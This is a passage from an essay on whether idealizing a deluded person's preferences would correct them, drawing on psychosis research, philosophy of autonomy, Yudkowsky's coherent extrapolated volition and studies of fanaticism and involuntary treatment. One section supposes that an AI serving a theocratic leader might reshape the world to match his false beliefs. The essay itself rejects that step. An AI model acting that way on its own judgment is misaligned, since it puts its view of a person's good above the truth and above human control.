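The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale is a questionnaire that separately measures self-reflectiveness, which includes willingness to consider that you are wrong, and self-certainty, which is confidence in your own judgment. Only seven of the 72 studies in the meta-analysis used it. Chen and Gao report that self-reflectiveness had no relation to cognitive performance, while patients with worse memory and lower IQ were somewhat more certain of themselves, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.23. More intelligent patients may therefore be slightly less sure of themselves but no more inclined to reconsider their beliefs.

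In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026) tested 75 people who had recently been in hospital with psychosis. General cognitive ability was unrelated to the severity of their delusions. Patients who were worse at revising an interpretation as new information came in tended to hold their delusions with more conviction, but this relationship was weak and narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.06). Still, the results suggest that responsiveness to evidence matters more than general ability.

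### Jumping to conclusions

Haste is the reasoning error that researchers have most often linked to delusions. They usually measure it with the beads task, which *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* explains. One jar holds 85% black beads and 15% white, and the other holds the reverse. The researcher hides the jars and shows the person beads from one of them, one at a time, until the person is ready to say which jar it is. Researchers call it "jumping to conclusions" when someone decides after one or two beads.

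Deciding this early is less rash than it sounds. Each black bead multiplies the odds on the mostly black jar by 85/15, so after two black beads the odds are 32 to 1, or about 97%. Healthy people usually ask for more beads anyway. In a harder version with a 60/40 split, two matching beads raise the probability to only 69%.

Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2016) reviewed 55 studies in *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias*. People with psychosis decided on less information than healthy people, by about half a standard deviation, and had four to six times the odds of deciding extremely early. The link with delusions themselves was weaker. Among people with psychosis, those who jumped to conclusions had about 1.5 times the odds of having a delusion. The number of beads people drew before deciding was almost unrelated to how severe their delusions were (*r* = −0.09,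 with a confidence interval that included zero).

Bell and colleagues report that, in recent meta-analyses, patients with current delusions drew about 0.6 fewer beads than patients without them, and 40% to 50% of patients showed no sign of jumping to conclusions. *Jumping to Conclusions About the Beads Task?* (2015) reports a small correlation between jumping to conclusions and delusion-like ideas in the general population, but no statistically significant one among 263 people with current delusions. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 42 studies, reports no meaningful relationship in any group, although people with current delusions jumped to conclusions more than the general population did. It adds that the tests may be poor measures.

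General intelligence could explain much of this pattern. In *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021) compared 817 people in their first episode of psychosis with 1,294 people from the same areas. IQ statistically accounted for 79% of the difference between the groups on the beads task, and the patients' scores were unrelated to their delusions. But among the healthy participants, people who drew fewer beads reported more psychotic-like experiences, even after the researchers adjusted for IQ.

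Haste also seems to explain how a delusion starts better than why it lasts. Daniel may have decided too quickly when he first suspected his neighbours, but he has had years to think about it since.

### Training people to think differently

Therapists have tried to improve patients' reasoning directly, which comes closer to the idealizer's experiment than comparing patients with one another. SlowMo is a therapy for paranoia with eight individual sessions and a phone app. It teaches people to notice when they are thinking fast, slow down and look for less threatening interpretations. In *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia*, Garety, Ward and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 361 people with psychosis and lasting paranoia to SlowMo plus usual care or to usual care alone. The table compares the start of the trial with 24 weeks later.

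| Measure | SlowMo | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoia, on a scale from 32 to 160 | 104.7 to 81.7 | 105.9 to 86.3 |
| Chance they gave to being mistaken | 35% to 45% | 35% to 38% |
| Could suggest another explanation | 44% to 54% | 48% to 52% |
| Jumped to conclusions on the 85:15 beads task | 57% to 34% | 46% to 37% |

The paranoia score at 24 weeks was the trial's main outcome. After adjustment, SlowMo lowered it by 5.3 points more than usual care did, which wasn't quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Of the four comparisons in the table, the only significant difference was in how likely people thought they were to be mistaken. Assessors who didn't know which treatment each person had received also found a larger drop in conviction with SlowMo (*d* = 0.43).

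SlowMo therefore seems to have made people less sure of their delusions without making them much better at the beads task or at thinking of alternatives. People's greater acceptance that they might be mistaken statistically accounted for about 40% of the therapy's effect at 12 weeks and 56% at 24 weeks. This explains less than it appears to, for the same reason as in the Feeling Safe trial. A reduction in worry accounted for about as much of the effect, although the therapy wasn't aimed at worry. The comparison group also had no extra time with a therapist, so some of the effect may come from friendly attention, as with befriending. The Health Research Authority's *SloMo2* describes a follow-up study that will train 60 therapists to deliver a revised version in ordinary health services.

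Metacognitive training is less direct, using exercises that don't challenge the patient's own delusion. Patients usually meet in groups for 8 to 16 weekly sessions, and the exercises show them how easily anyone can jump to conclusions or be overconfident. The meta-analysis *Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis* combines 40 reports on 1,816 people and finds that the training reduced delusions, hallucinations and reasoning biases. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, which pools earlier meta-analyses, puts the effect on hallucinations, delusions and similar symptoms at about half a standard deviation (*g* = 0.47).

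The training's effect on the biases themselves seems smaller. In *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 meta-analyses and found that psychological treatments, including this one, had only small effects on biases. So patients may improve partly for other reasons, such as meeting people with similar problems. Samson and colleagues also found fairly good evidence that people who hold their delusions with more conviction are less flexible about their beliefs, but they warn that the measures of flexibility overlap with the symptoms.

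Reviewers disagree about how the training changes patients' attitudes to their own beliefs. Chen and Gao report that the most consistent change is a drop in patients' certainty about their own judgment. *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia* describes a meta-analysis in which patients were still more willing to reflect at follow-up, but the change in certainty hadn't lasted. The benefit doesn't seem to come from better memory or attention, which the training hardly affects.

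### Using good reasoning to defend a belief

Some psychologists argue that skilled reasoners are especially good at defending what they already believe. The best-known evidence comes from Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 Americans the results of an invented study. For some participants, it was a trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among people who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The users did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the non-users, but someone who looks only at the 223 could conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers got this right more often.

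Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. Numerate people were much more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. As a result, numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than less numerate ones did. Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerate people check the arithmetic only when they dislike their first impression.

Later studies have cast doubt on this. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) failed to replicate the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans.

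Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) may have found part of the explanation. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, they separated people's political loyalties from their existing beliefs about the facts. More sophisticated thinkers tended to be more influenced by their existing beliefs, but not more influenced by their loyalties. The finding about beliefs is more relevant to Daniel, who has no party to support but has a very strong belief about his water. Judging new information by what you already believe isn't necessarily irrational, as the Bayesian examples showed, but someone who does it more thoroughly will benefit less from evidence that contradicts a false belief. None of these studies was about delusions, so they only show that the pattern is possible.

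The mathematician John Nash reasoned well both before his delusions began and as he came to reject them. He developed schizophrenia at about thirty, after doing the work on game theory for which he shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics. In his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls giving up his delusional ideas during hospital stays and going back to mathematics before the delusions returned. He writes that he eventually began to reject them intellectually, starting with the political ones, which he had come to regard as a hopeless waste of effort.

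Nash's mathematical talent evidently didn't protect him, though he gave his own reasoning some credit for his recovery. He may have been right, but his illness could also have eased for other reasons, making the delusions easier to reject. He describes the first step as a judgment about effort. Daniel would make a similar judgment if he abandoned a campaign that had only a 10% chance of success, and he might do so long before he doubted the plot.

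### Where Daniel's mistake lies

A year of error-free thought would help Daniel most if his delusion rested on a mistake that his other beliefs could expose. Suppose he first put the odds of a plot at 1 to 54. His water then tasted bitter on ten mornings in a row. He thought that poison was certain to make the water bitter and that his old pipes had an even chance of doing so. He therefore doubled the odds each morning and reached 19 to 1, or 95%.

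But Daniel also knows that old pipes would make the water bitter *every* morning. After the first bitter glass, he should expect the next nine on either explanation, so he should have doubled the odds only once. That gives odds of 1 to 27, or a probability of about 3.6%. By the figures used earlier, he would stay in his house and drop the campaign, though he would still buy bottled water. He can see this without new evidence and without anyone telling him that the water is safe.

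Suppose instead that he never did any such calculation, and one day just found it obvious that the neighbours were poisoning him. Then there is no faulty step to find. If he became more consistent, he would bring his views of the neighbours, the police and the laboratory into line with the plot, and with more time he could plan a better campaign. To do better, he would have to ask how he came to be so sure, and whether he would accept such weak grounds for a belief about anyone else's neighbours. The SlowMo results suggest that people can learn to take this kind of question a little more seriously, but high intelligence doesn't seem to make them ask it.

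An idealizer who wants to know what Daniel would conclude "without error" therefore has to decide whether an unsupported starting point counts as an error. If it doesn't, the idealized Daniel may still believe in the plot and be better at defending it. If it does, the idealizer needs a standard for how much support a belief should have, and Daniel may not share that standard.

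## Extrapolating toward the person one wishes to be

An idealizer who doesn't want to impose a standard of good thinking on Daniel could use Daniel's own. Most people wish they were different in some way, perhaps calmer, kinder or harder to fool, so the idealizer could ask what Daniel would want if he became the man he wishes to be. This relies on reflective endorsement, which means approving of one's own desires or beliefs after considering them. It seems respectful because Daniel chooses the direction of every change, but he is deluded when he chooses, and the delusion may affect what kind of man he wishes to be.

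### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the best-known account of reflective endorsement, Harry Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their own desires. He compares two addicts who can't resist their craving for a drug. One hates the craving and wishes a different desire would guide his actions. When he gives in, he feels moved by a force other than himself. The other is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it began to fade. If we idealized each man according to his own wishes about himself, the first would lose his craving and the second would keep it.

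Daniel could be like either of them. Suppose he is tired of lying awake and wishes he could stop being afraid. Without the fear he would be happier, but he would still be 95% sure of the plot and would calmly go on buying bottled water. His preference for bottled water would depend on the delusion as much as before. Suppose instead that he thinks he was naive to trust his neighbours for so long, and wishes he were more watchful and persistent. If he became that man, he would look harder for signs of poison and put more effort into his campaign, so the idealization would amplify the delusion's influence.

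Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. If we go up a level and ask whether Daniel wants to want to be watchful, he will probably say yes as long as he thinks someone is poisoning him.

### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better, and were more like the people they wish to be, and then act on that prediction. Ideally, its predictions would match the results of inserting new knowledge into each person's mind, having them think for a year, and watching their opinions develop over fifty years of growing up.

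| Clause | What it means | What it could mean for Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | The person has true beliefs | He knows that the water is safe |
| "Thought faster" | The person has more time and intelligence | He finds better ways to get whatever he still wants |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | The person changes as they would like to | He becomes less afraid, or more watchful |
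| "Had grown up farther together" | The person develops among other people | He spends years in company instead of alone with his suspicions |
| "Converges rather than diverges" | The AI leaves options open where the person's future choices are unpredictable | It doesn't choose between furniture and rivers for him |
| "Cohere rather than interfere" | The AI acts on wishes that people broadly share | Hardly anyone else wants to expose his neighbours |
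| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | People decide which of their desires should count | He could exclude his fear, or his doubts |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself | People could agree on a different way to treat delusions |

To illustrate the clause about the people we wish we were, Yudkowsky describes a Fred who wants to be free of hatred. This Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. We can predict that with less hatred, Fred would give up the plan and be horrified by it, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

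The same clause could help with Daniel's grudge against his neighbours, which might persist after he learns they are innocent. If he wishes he were kinder, extrapolating that wish would weaken the grudge. This works only if he regards his hatred as a fault, because the clause would preserve a hatred he is proud of.

Yudkowsky also uses "distance" to describe how far an extrapolation goes. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. Daniel doesn't fit this scale well, because he would easily understand a version of himself who drinks from the tap and chats with the neighbours, but would think that man had been fooled. Perhaps no amount of education would change his mind.

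Distance matters because Yudkowsky wants distant selves to have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. In his example, our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. Similarly, Daniel's undeluded self could advise him not to sell his house, which would be hard to undo, but not choose a new career for him. Yudkowsky came to doubt that such rules belong in the starting procedure, and suggested that people might add them later.

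CEV also combines everyone's wishes, so one man's delusion would have very little effect on the outcome. Daniel's neighbours would be safe from his campaign even if idealization didn't correct his delusion and he still wanted to pursue it.

### People who endorse their delusions

Many philosophers define autonomy, or governing one's own life, as acting on desires one endorses. This definition is value-neutral, since it doesn't require anyone to value the right things. Ayob argues that someone who accepts it must also accept that some people with delusions are autonomous.

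The usual reply, that the illness has distorted the endorsement, is plausible if the person endorses the delusion only during episodes. But some people still endorse their experiences when they are well. Rod Harvey, who was diagnosed with manic depression in the late 1980s, felt during his episodes that he was walking with angels. He limited his medication to keep these experiences, although he knew from about twenty years with the diagnosis that he took dangerous risks when manic. He told an interviewer that he did not regret "for a second" being born with the condition.

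Ayob considers three ways to show that a delusion undermines autonomy even in cases like this. The first is to call the delusion a disease that takes over the person's judgment, but no biological theory yet explains how it would do that.

The second is to say that people with delusions are too irrational to govern themselves. But people without delusions can also ignore evidence against a cherished belief, even a bizarre one, and we still let them run their own lives. Requiring rationality only of people with delusions would be a double standard. Requiring it of everyone would treat rationality as an excellence that people must have whether or not they value it. Ayob calls this a perfectionist view of autonomy, and it is no longer value-neutral.

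The third is to blame the strange experiences behind the delusion, which can be distressing enough to leave people unable to make sense of their lives. But some people find that the experiences make their lives more coherent. One woman told hospital staff during a psychotic episode that she was having an "incredible mystical experience". More than eight years later she still described it that way, and said it had made sense of everything that had ever happened to her. Ayob concludes that the distress can impair autonomy, as a bereavement can, but that a delusion by itself does not.

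We could accept this conclusion or give up value-neutrality. Ayob reports that Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues gave up value-neutrality in *Mental Capacity and Decisional Autonomy* (2009). They start from the norms of psychiatric practice and look for a theory of autonomy that justifies them, which leads them to a value-laden theory. This approach has some appeal, because clinicians see what happens to patients whose choices depend on delusions, and a theory on which nothing is wrong with those choices may be missing something. But the theory then depends on the judgment of psychiatrists, who once classified homosexuality as a mental illness.

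Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) defends a value-laden view without relying on psychiatric practice. Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up admiring his father and has people tortured on a whim. JoJo fully endorses his desires, and they express the person he wants to be. Wolf argues that he still isn't responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. For Wolf, self-government also requires sanity, roughly the ability to see the world, including its values, as it is. Frankfurt replied that irrational forces can warp a person's life without making the person unfree.

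Ayob's argument probably covers fewer people than it first appears to. It applies most clearly to people who have endorsed their outlook for years, including when they were well. Daniel's delusion has been continuous since it began, so we don't know whether he would endorse his campaign if he were free of the delusion.

The argument also has limited consequences for idealized preferences. Ron autonomously asks for a drug that won't cure his pneumonia, but he would still prefer the other drug if he were informed. Daniel could have every right to run his own life and still be wrong about his water. The argument matters more when someone's wish about himself conflicts with better information. The man who feels a communion with speaking trees may wish above all to stay as he is. Giving him true beliefs anyway ranks truth above what he values, and Ayob says a neutral theory can't justify that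 ranking.

Yudkowsky faces a similar problem with infants and people who have brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. If an AI extrapolated each person's wishes separately, it might find that some of them didn't want what other people would call rescue. An infant might become a strange "super-infant" instead of an adult, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at adulthood. This is one reason Yudkowsky starts from humanity's combined wishes. He suggests that people might agree on which states of mind are acceptable starting points and require everyone else to grow into one first. A majority could accept or reject delusional states as starting points, and either decision would be a value judgment.

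### Fanatics who would rather be more zealous

Fanatics also endorse their convictions, usually with other people's support. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how fanatics might use powerful AI, argues that idealizing their preferences won't necessarily make them less fanatical. It calls CEV largely outdated but uses it to illustrate the broader idea that AI should serve people's idealized preferences.

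The essay's main claim is that many fanatics want their existing beliefs vindicated more than they want to find out what is true. When reality conflicts with those beliefs, they often try to change reality. Yigal Amir, for example, assassinated the Israeli prime minister in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true. Someone who thinks God has already revealed the truth may regard learning more as a temptation. If an AI helped him become more like the person he wished he were, he might become more devout and zealous. An earlier essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, argues that fanatical ideologies explicitly forbid questioning, so they would probably resist any process designed to change people's minds.

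*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical theocratic leader who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about him might prefer to spare him this and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

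That last step doesn't follow for CEV, because the AI would only have to predict what the leader would want if he knew the truth. It wouldn't have to tell him, just as a friend can work out which box Fred wants without asking him. The leader's dread of learning the truth is a good reason to be gentle with him, but it doesn't show that an informed version of him would still want to torture people.

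The essay also cites surveys to suggest that indifference to evidence is common. It cites work by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues for the claim that around 20% of people in Western societies do not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. But a note explains that these people scored below the midpoint on average on a questionnaire, meaning they leaned towards disagreeing with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Someone could lean that way and still want to know whether their water was safe. The essay also reports from the World Values Survey that about 30% of Americans side with their religion when it conflicts with science, as do more than half of people in Iran and more than 90% in Pakistan. These answers describe people's present attitudes, not their idealized preferences, and the essay grants that most people's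 idealized preferences might put truth first.

In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, the philosopher Paul Katsafanas (2019) offers an explanation of why fanatics won't give up their values. He begins with sacred values, which people refuse to question or trade against anything else. Someone can have a sacred value without being a fanatic, as a peaceful monk might. The fanatic also needs the value to hold his sense of self together, feels it is threatened when other people don't share it, and belongs to a group that defines itself by it.

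If Katsafanas is right, removing a fanatic's conviction may only lead him to adopt another. In 2017 Devon Arthurs, an American neo-Nazi who had recently converted to Islam, told police he had killed his two neo-Nazi roommates. Katsafanas thinks Arthurs exchanged one violent ideology for another and that, for people like him, what they believe matters less than how unconditionally they can believe it. A single case can't establish that, but it is a reason to doubt that a fanatic would become moderate if he lost his doctrine.

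### Inserting the facts

A fanatic's refusal to consider evidence doesn't prevent an AI from predicting what he would want if he had true beliefs. Whether his certainty would survive depends on which beliefs the AI replaces. Katsafanas describes Charles Freeman, a farmer in nineteenth-century Massachusetts who killed his young daughter because he believed God was testing him as he had tested Abraham. Freeman expected her to rise from the dead on the third day, and convinced about twenty fellow Adventists that she would. When she didn't, he was untroubled, and said that a "day" in scripture could be any length.

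Charles Freeman already knew the fact that should have ended his certainty, so adding it to his knowledge would have changed nothing. To change what he wanted, we would have to replace his belief that God had spoken to him. He would then know that he had killed his daughter for nothing. It is hard to say what he would want after that, or whether he would want to go on living.

Sacred values cause a further difficulty if we treat them as having infinite weight. Daniel gave exposing the plot a utility of 200, so he dropped the campaign once the probability of a plot fell to 0.001. If exposing poisoners had infinite utility for him, the campaign's expected utility would be 0.001 × ∞, which is still infinite. He would continue at any probability above zero, and an honest idealizer can rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. If the campaign might also violate a sacred value, for instance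 by destroying an innocent family, its expected utility would be ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Few people with sacred values calculate like this, but the example shows that correcting a belief enough to change an ordinary preference can leave a sacred one unchanged or undefined.

Some fanatical wishes may not depend on a factual mistake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked whether, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people forever. To find people who seemed to mean it, the researchers counted only those who agreed, said elsewhere that the worst people should suffer forever, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. These respondents made up 11–14% of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Since most people in China are not religious, correcting religious beliefs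 might not remove the wish. But the samples weren't representative, many participants contradicted themselves, and probably few had thought hard about the question.

The fanatic could also prevent the correction. CEV includes the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which lets people decide which parts of themselves should count. A devout man could say, "If I ever lost my faith, don't listen to me." Daniel could say the same about a future Daniel who trusts his neighbours, since he would assume that they had manipulated him.

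Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether the fanatic chooses what to become before or after he learns more. Yudkowsky's remarks on wisdom suggest the latter. He says that people can't find out what wisdom is by asking their wiser self, because they would first need to know which self was wiser. But they can ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then use that definition for the next step. If the same applies to being a better person, the fanatic learns the facts first and may no longer admire zeal when he chooses what to become.

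This is a good reply to the claim that CEV would make fanatics more zealous, but it puts knowledge ahead of the fanatic's own wishes about himself. Most people would accept that priority, because they would want to know if they were making a terrible mistake. The devout man rejects it, and an idealizer who answers that the man would accept it if he knew more is already assuming that knowledge comes first.

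### Growing up with other people

Yudkowsky wants the AI's prediction of what people would become to include how they would influence one another, rather than assume they made their decisions "alone in a padded cell". Other people's influence may help Daniel more than the facts do. Befriending alone seemed to weaken patients' delusions in the Feeling Safe trial, and years of ordinary friendship might do more. Those friendships would also give him something to care about besides the plot.

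Fanatics already have people around them who share their beliefs. Charles Freeman's friends came to his house, looked at the dead child and agreed that she would rise. The clause about growing up together therefore helps only if the fanatic grows up with people outside his group, and Katsafanas's account suggests that he may experience their disagreement as an attack. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes how opposing extremists can make each other worse, as Communists and Nazis did in Weimar Germany. Yudkowsky suggests that people's extrapolated wishes might rule out some kinds of influence, but that would require someone to have good judgment already.

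In his own discussion of fanatics, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a safe superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen. They need advice that could correct deep errors he doesn't know he has, and that he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more and had grown up farther together with humanity, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. They could accept this advice themselves because they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam in the end.

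*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that this works only if fanatics need humility to build such an AI, and they might instead steal or copy the technology. The Nazis built rockets and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming more open-minded. The objection seems right about who might control an AI. But the story also suggests how to get a fanatic to agree to a fair procedure, and a note in the essay suggests something similar. If he is sure that he is right, he should expect more knowledge to vindicate him, so he may accept a procedure that he would reject if he had any doubts.

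Accounts by people who have left extremist groups give some idea of how convictions change. *Why They Leave* (Altier et al., 2017) examines 87 autobiographical accounts of leaving terrorist groups. People more often left because something drove them out, such as disillusionment with the group's strategy or disputes with its leaders, than because something outside attracted them. Losing faith in the ideology was neither the most common cause nor a necessary one, so a fanatic's behaviour could improve long before his beliefs did. However, former members who write memoirs are unusual, and many other members never leave.

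Some people do reason their way out of extremist beliefs. Aimen Dean, a Saudi-born member of al-Qaeda who became a British spy, recounts in *Nine Lives* (2018) that he began to doubt the group after it bombed two American embassies in 1998. He looked up the medieval ruling that al-Qaeda used to justify killing civilians and decided that it concerned a quite different situation. His own religion gave him reasons to object, so he didn't have to accept an outsider's standards. Extrapolating from Dean's beliefs in 1998 might have led to the same conclusion, but extrapolating from those of a comrade who cared less about what the ruling said might not have.

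### Which self to extrapolate toward

Yudkowsky is fairly hopeful that people's wishes would become more alike as they learned more and grew closer to the people they wish to be. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), which *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes, Joe Carlsmith asks why we should expect this. He argues that if we doubt that an AI's values would end up matching ours, we should also wonder whether other people's would, and gives Stalin as an example.

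In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about a single person. There are many ways to make someone better informed and more reflective, and the resulting versions of that person may disagree. Each may be confident and approve of how they got there. We can't choose between them by asking what the original person would want on reflection, because each version is a result of that reflection. Carlsmith concludes that people may sometimes have to decide what to value without an ideal self to settle it for them.

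Daniel's wishes about himself could lead to this kind of disagreement. Suppose he wishes he were a better neighbour and also less naive. Three laboratories then test his water and find it clean.

| Which wish comes first | How he sees the laboratories | His probability of a plot after three clean results |
|---|---|---|
| To be a better neighbour | He trusts all three | 0.3% |
| To be less naive | He thinks that any plotters would have an even chance of controlling all three | 90% |

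The first Daniel drinks from the tap and is embarrassed that he ever thought being less naive meant suspecting the people next door. The second is still planning his campaign and thinks being a good neighbour means protecting the rest of the street. Each has fulfilled the wishes to be less naive and to be a good neighbour, as he now understands them, and each would say the other went wrong at the start. The present Daniel has both wishes and may never have ranked them.

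We could avoid this by telling Daniel that the water is safe before he changes in any other way, but that would be belief substitution, and his wishes about himself would have done nothing to correct the delusion. Yudkowsky accepts that the order of the steps could matter for humanity as a whole. If one order didn't produce a coherent answer, he would let the AI try a second and give up if that failed too. But a test for coherence wouldn't detect the problem in Daniel's case, because both versions of him are coherent.

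## What patients endorse after they recover

An idealized Daniel can't be interviewed, but some patients recover from delusions and can say what they now think of the things they wanted when they were ill. Suppose a hospital treats Daniel against his will and his delusion fades. He comes home to the same house and remembers how afraid he was, but now he drinks from the tap. This recovered Daniel is probably the closest real counterpart to the idealized one.

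Psychiatrists have long justified treating patients who refuse by pointing to others who approved of their treatment once they recovered. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory, because it predicts that patients will later be glad that doctors overruled them. Researchers have tested this by asking patients, and the answers depend a good deal on who counts as recovered.

### Measuring insight and capacity

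The psychiatrist Anthony David distinguished the three parts of insight in 1990. An interview called the Expanded Schedule for the Assessment of Insight combines them into a score out of 28. For the part about recognising symptoms, interviewers pick out thoughts or feelings they have already judged to be symptoms and ask how the patient explains them. Daniel's score would be meaningful only if the interviewer was right that there was no plot.

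Researchers often assess capacity with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. The interviewer tells the patient about their illness and the risks and benefits of each treatment option, then rates each of the abilities that capacity requires. One of these is appreciation, which here means accepting that the information applies to oneself. If Daniel explained exactly what antipsychotic drugs do but insisted that they had nothing to do with him, he would do well on understanding and badly on appreciation. Among patients who understand the information, appreciation matters more to judgments of capacity in psychiatric hospitals, while reasoning matters more in medical ones.

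In *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients*, Owen, David and colleagues (2009) examined how far insight and capacity coincide by interviewing 200 people soon after they entered the Maudsley Hospital in London. The researchers judged that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. These patients scored an average of 9.8 for insight, compared with 23.2 for the others.

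Insight and capacity were closely related among the 93 patients with psychotic disorders such as schizophrenia, 24 of whom had capacity. In a random pair of these patients, one with capacity and one without, the one with capacity would have the higher insight score about 92% of the time. Scores on reasoning puzzles did not reliably distinguish patients with capacity from those without, which fits the weak link between intelligence and insight in other research.

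The part of the insight score that measures acceptance of treatment predicted capacity no better than the other two parts did. This counts against the idea that insight and capacity coincide only because doctors attribute both to patients who agree to take their medication.

Insight was a poorer guide to capacity in patients without psychosis. One woman with depression correctly said that her low mood came from a depressive illness, which earned her full marks on that question. But she experienced the illness as guilt and punishment, so treating it made no sense to her, and she could not use her knowledge of the diagnosis to make a decision. Owen and colleagues concluded that she lacked capacity.

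### Looking back on treatment

The researchers followed up the 115 Maudsley patients who had lacked capacity. They reached 94 of them, either when the patients left hospital or after a month. By then 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of those said that doctors had made the right decisions on their behalf. Patients who still lacked capacity were much less likely to say so. Among the 21 who had regained capacity after a compulsory admission, 17 agreed that the doctors' decisions were right for them.

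Other researchers have asked patients similar questions without first checking their capacity. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* reports on 433 patients at hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, about a third of them involuntary. For *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023), Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu interviewed 131 involuntary patients in South Africa as they were leaving hospital. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, also describes English research with the longest follow-up of these studies.

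| Patients | When researchers asked | Share of patients they reached | Share who thought the admission or treatment was right or necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, had regained capacity | At discharge or after a month | 82% of all who had lacked capacity | 83% (29 of 35) |
| London, still lacked capacity | At discharge or after a month | As above | 41% (20 of the 49 who answered) |
| Pennsylvania and Virginia, had denied needing hospital | Some weeks after discharge | 62% of the whole sample | 52% (33 of 64) |
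| KwaZulu-Natal, involuntary | At discharge | 96% of those they approached | 62% |
| Ten European countries, involuntary | After three months | 67% | 63% |
| England, involuntary | After a year | 51% | 40% |

The differences are hard to interpret because the researchers asked different questions and studied different patients. Among involuntary patients in eleven European countries, approval rose from 55% after one month to 63% after three.

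Missing patients could change the approval rate considerably. In England, researchers interviewed 778 people at the start and only 396 a year later, of whom about 158 approved. If everyone lost to follow-up had approved, the rate would be 69%, and if none had, it would be 20%. The researchers had also missed half of the eligible patients at the start.

### What approval is evidence of

The highest figure in the table partly reflects how the researchers chose the group. To regain capacity, patients generally had to appreciate that what the doctors told them about their illness applied to them. Someone who still thought the doctors had invented the illness would be unlikely to pass, so the 35 patients who regained capacity were mostly people who had come to see things as their doctors did. Even so, six of them did not say that the doctors had decided correctly. The 29 who did say so made up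 less than a third of the 94 patients the researchers reached.

The South African results have a similar problem. Patients with good insight were more likely to feel relieved about their admission (69% compared with 40%). But patients score higher on the insight questionnaire if they say the hospital stay was necessary, so it partly measures approval of the admission.

The American results may be the most useful for Daniel's case, because he doesn't think he is ill. Of the 23 patients who denied both that they had a mental illness and that they needed to be in hospital, only eight later decided that they had needed to be there. Some of the 23 may have remained ill, so we can't infer what Daniel would say if he fully recovered. But the results suggest that doctors who override someone like him shouldn't count on his agreement within a few weeks.

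Patients might also say they approve so that they can go home. The Maudsley researchers tried to prevent this by telling patients that their answers wouldn't affect their care. The American patients had already left hospital and spoke to researchers who were not their doctors.

There is good evidence that many of the American patients changed their minds specifically about whether they had needed to be in hospital. A better mood could also make people kinder about the past, but it should then have made these patients remember the whole admission more fondly. Instead, they reported as much coercion and as little fairness as they had at the start, and were no happier about the experience. Random wavering doesn't explain the change well either, since 33 patients moved towards thinking they had needed hospital and only nine moved away.

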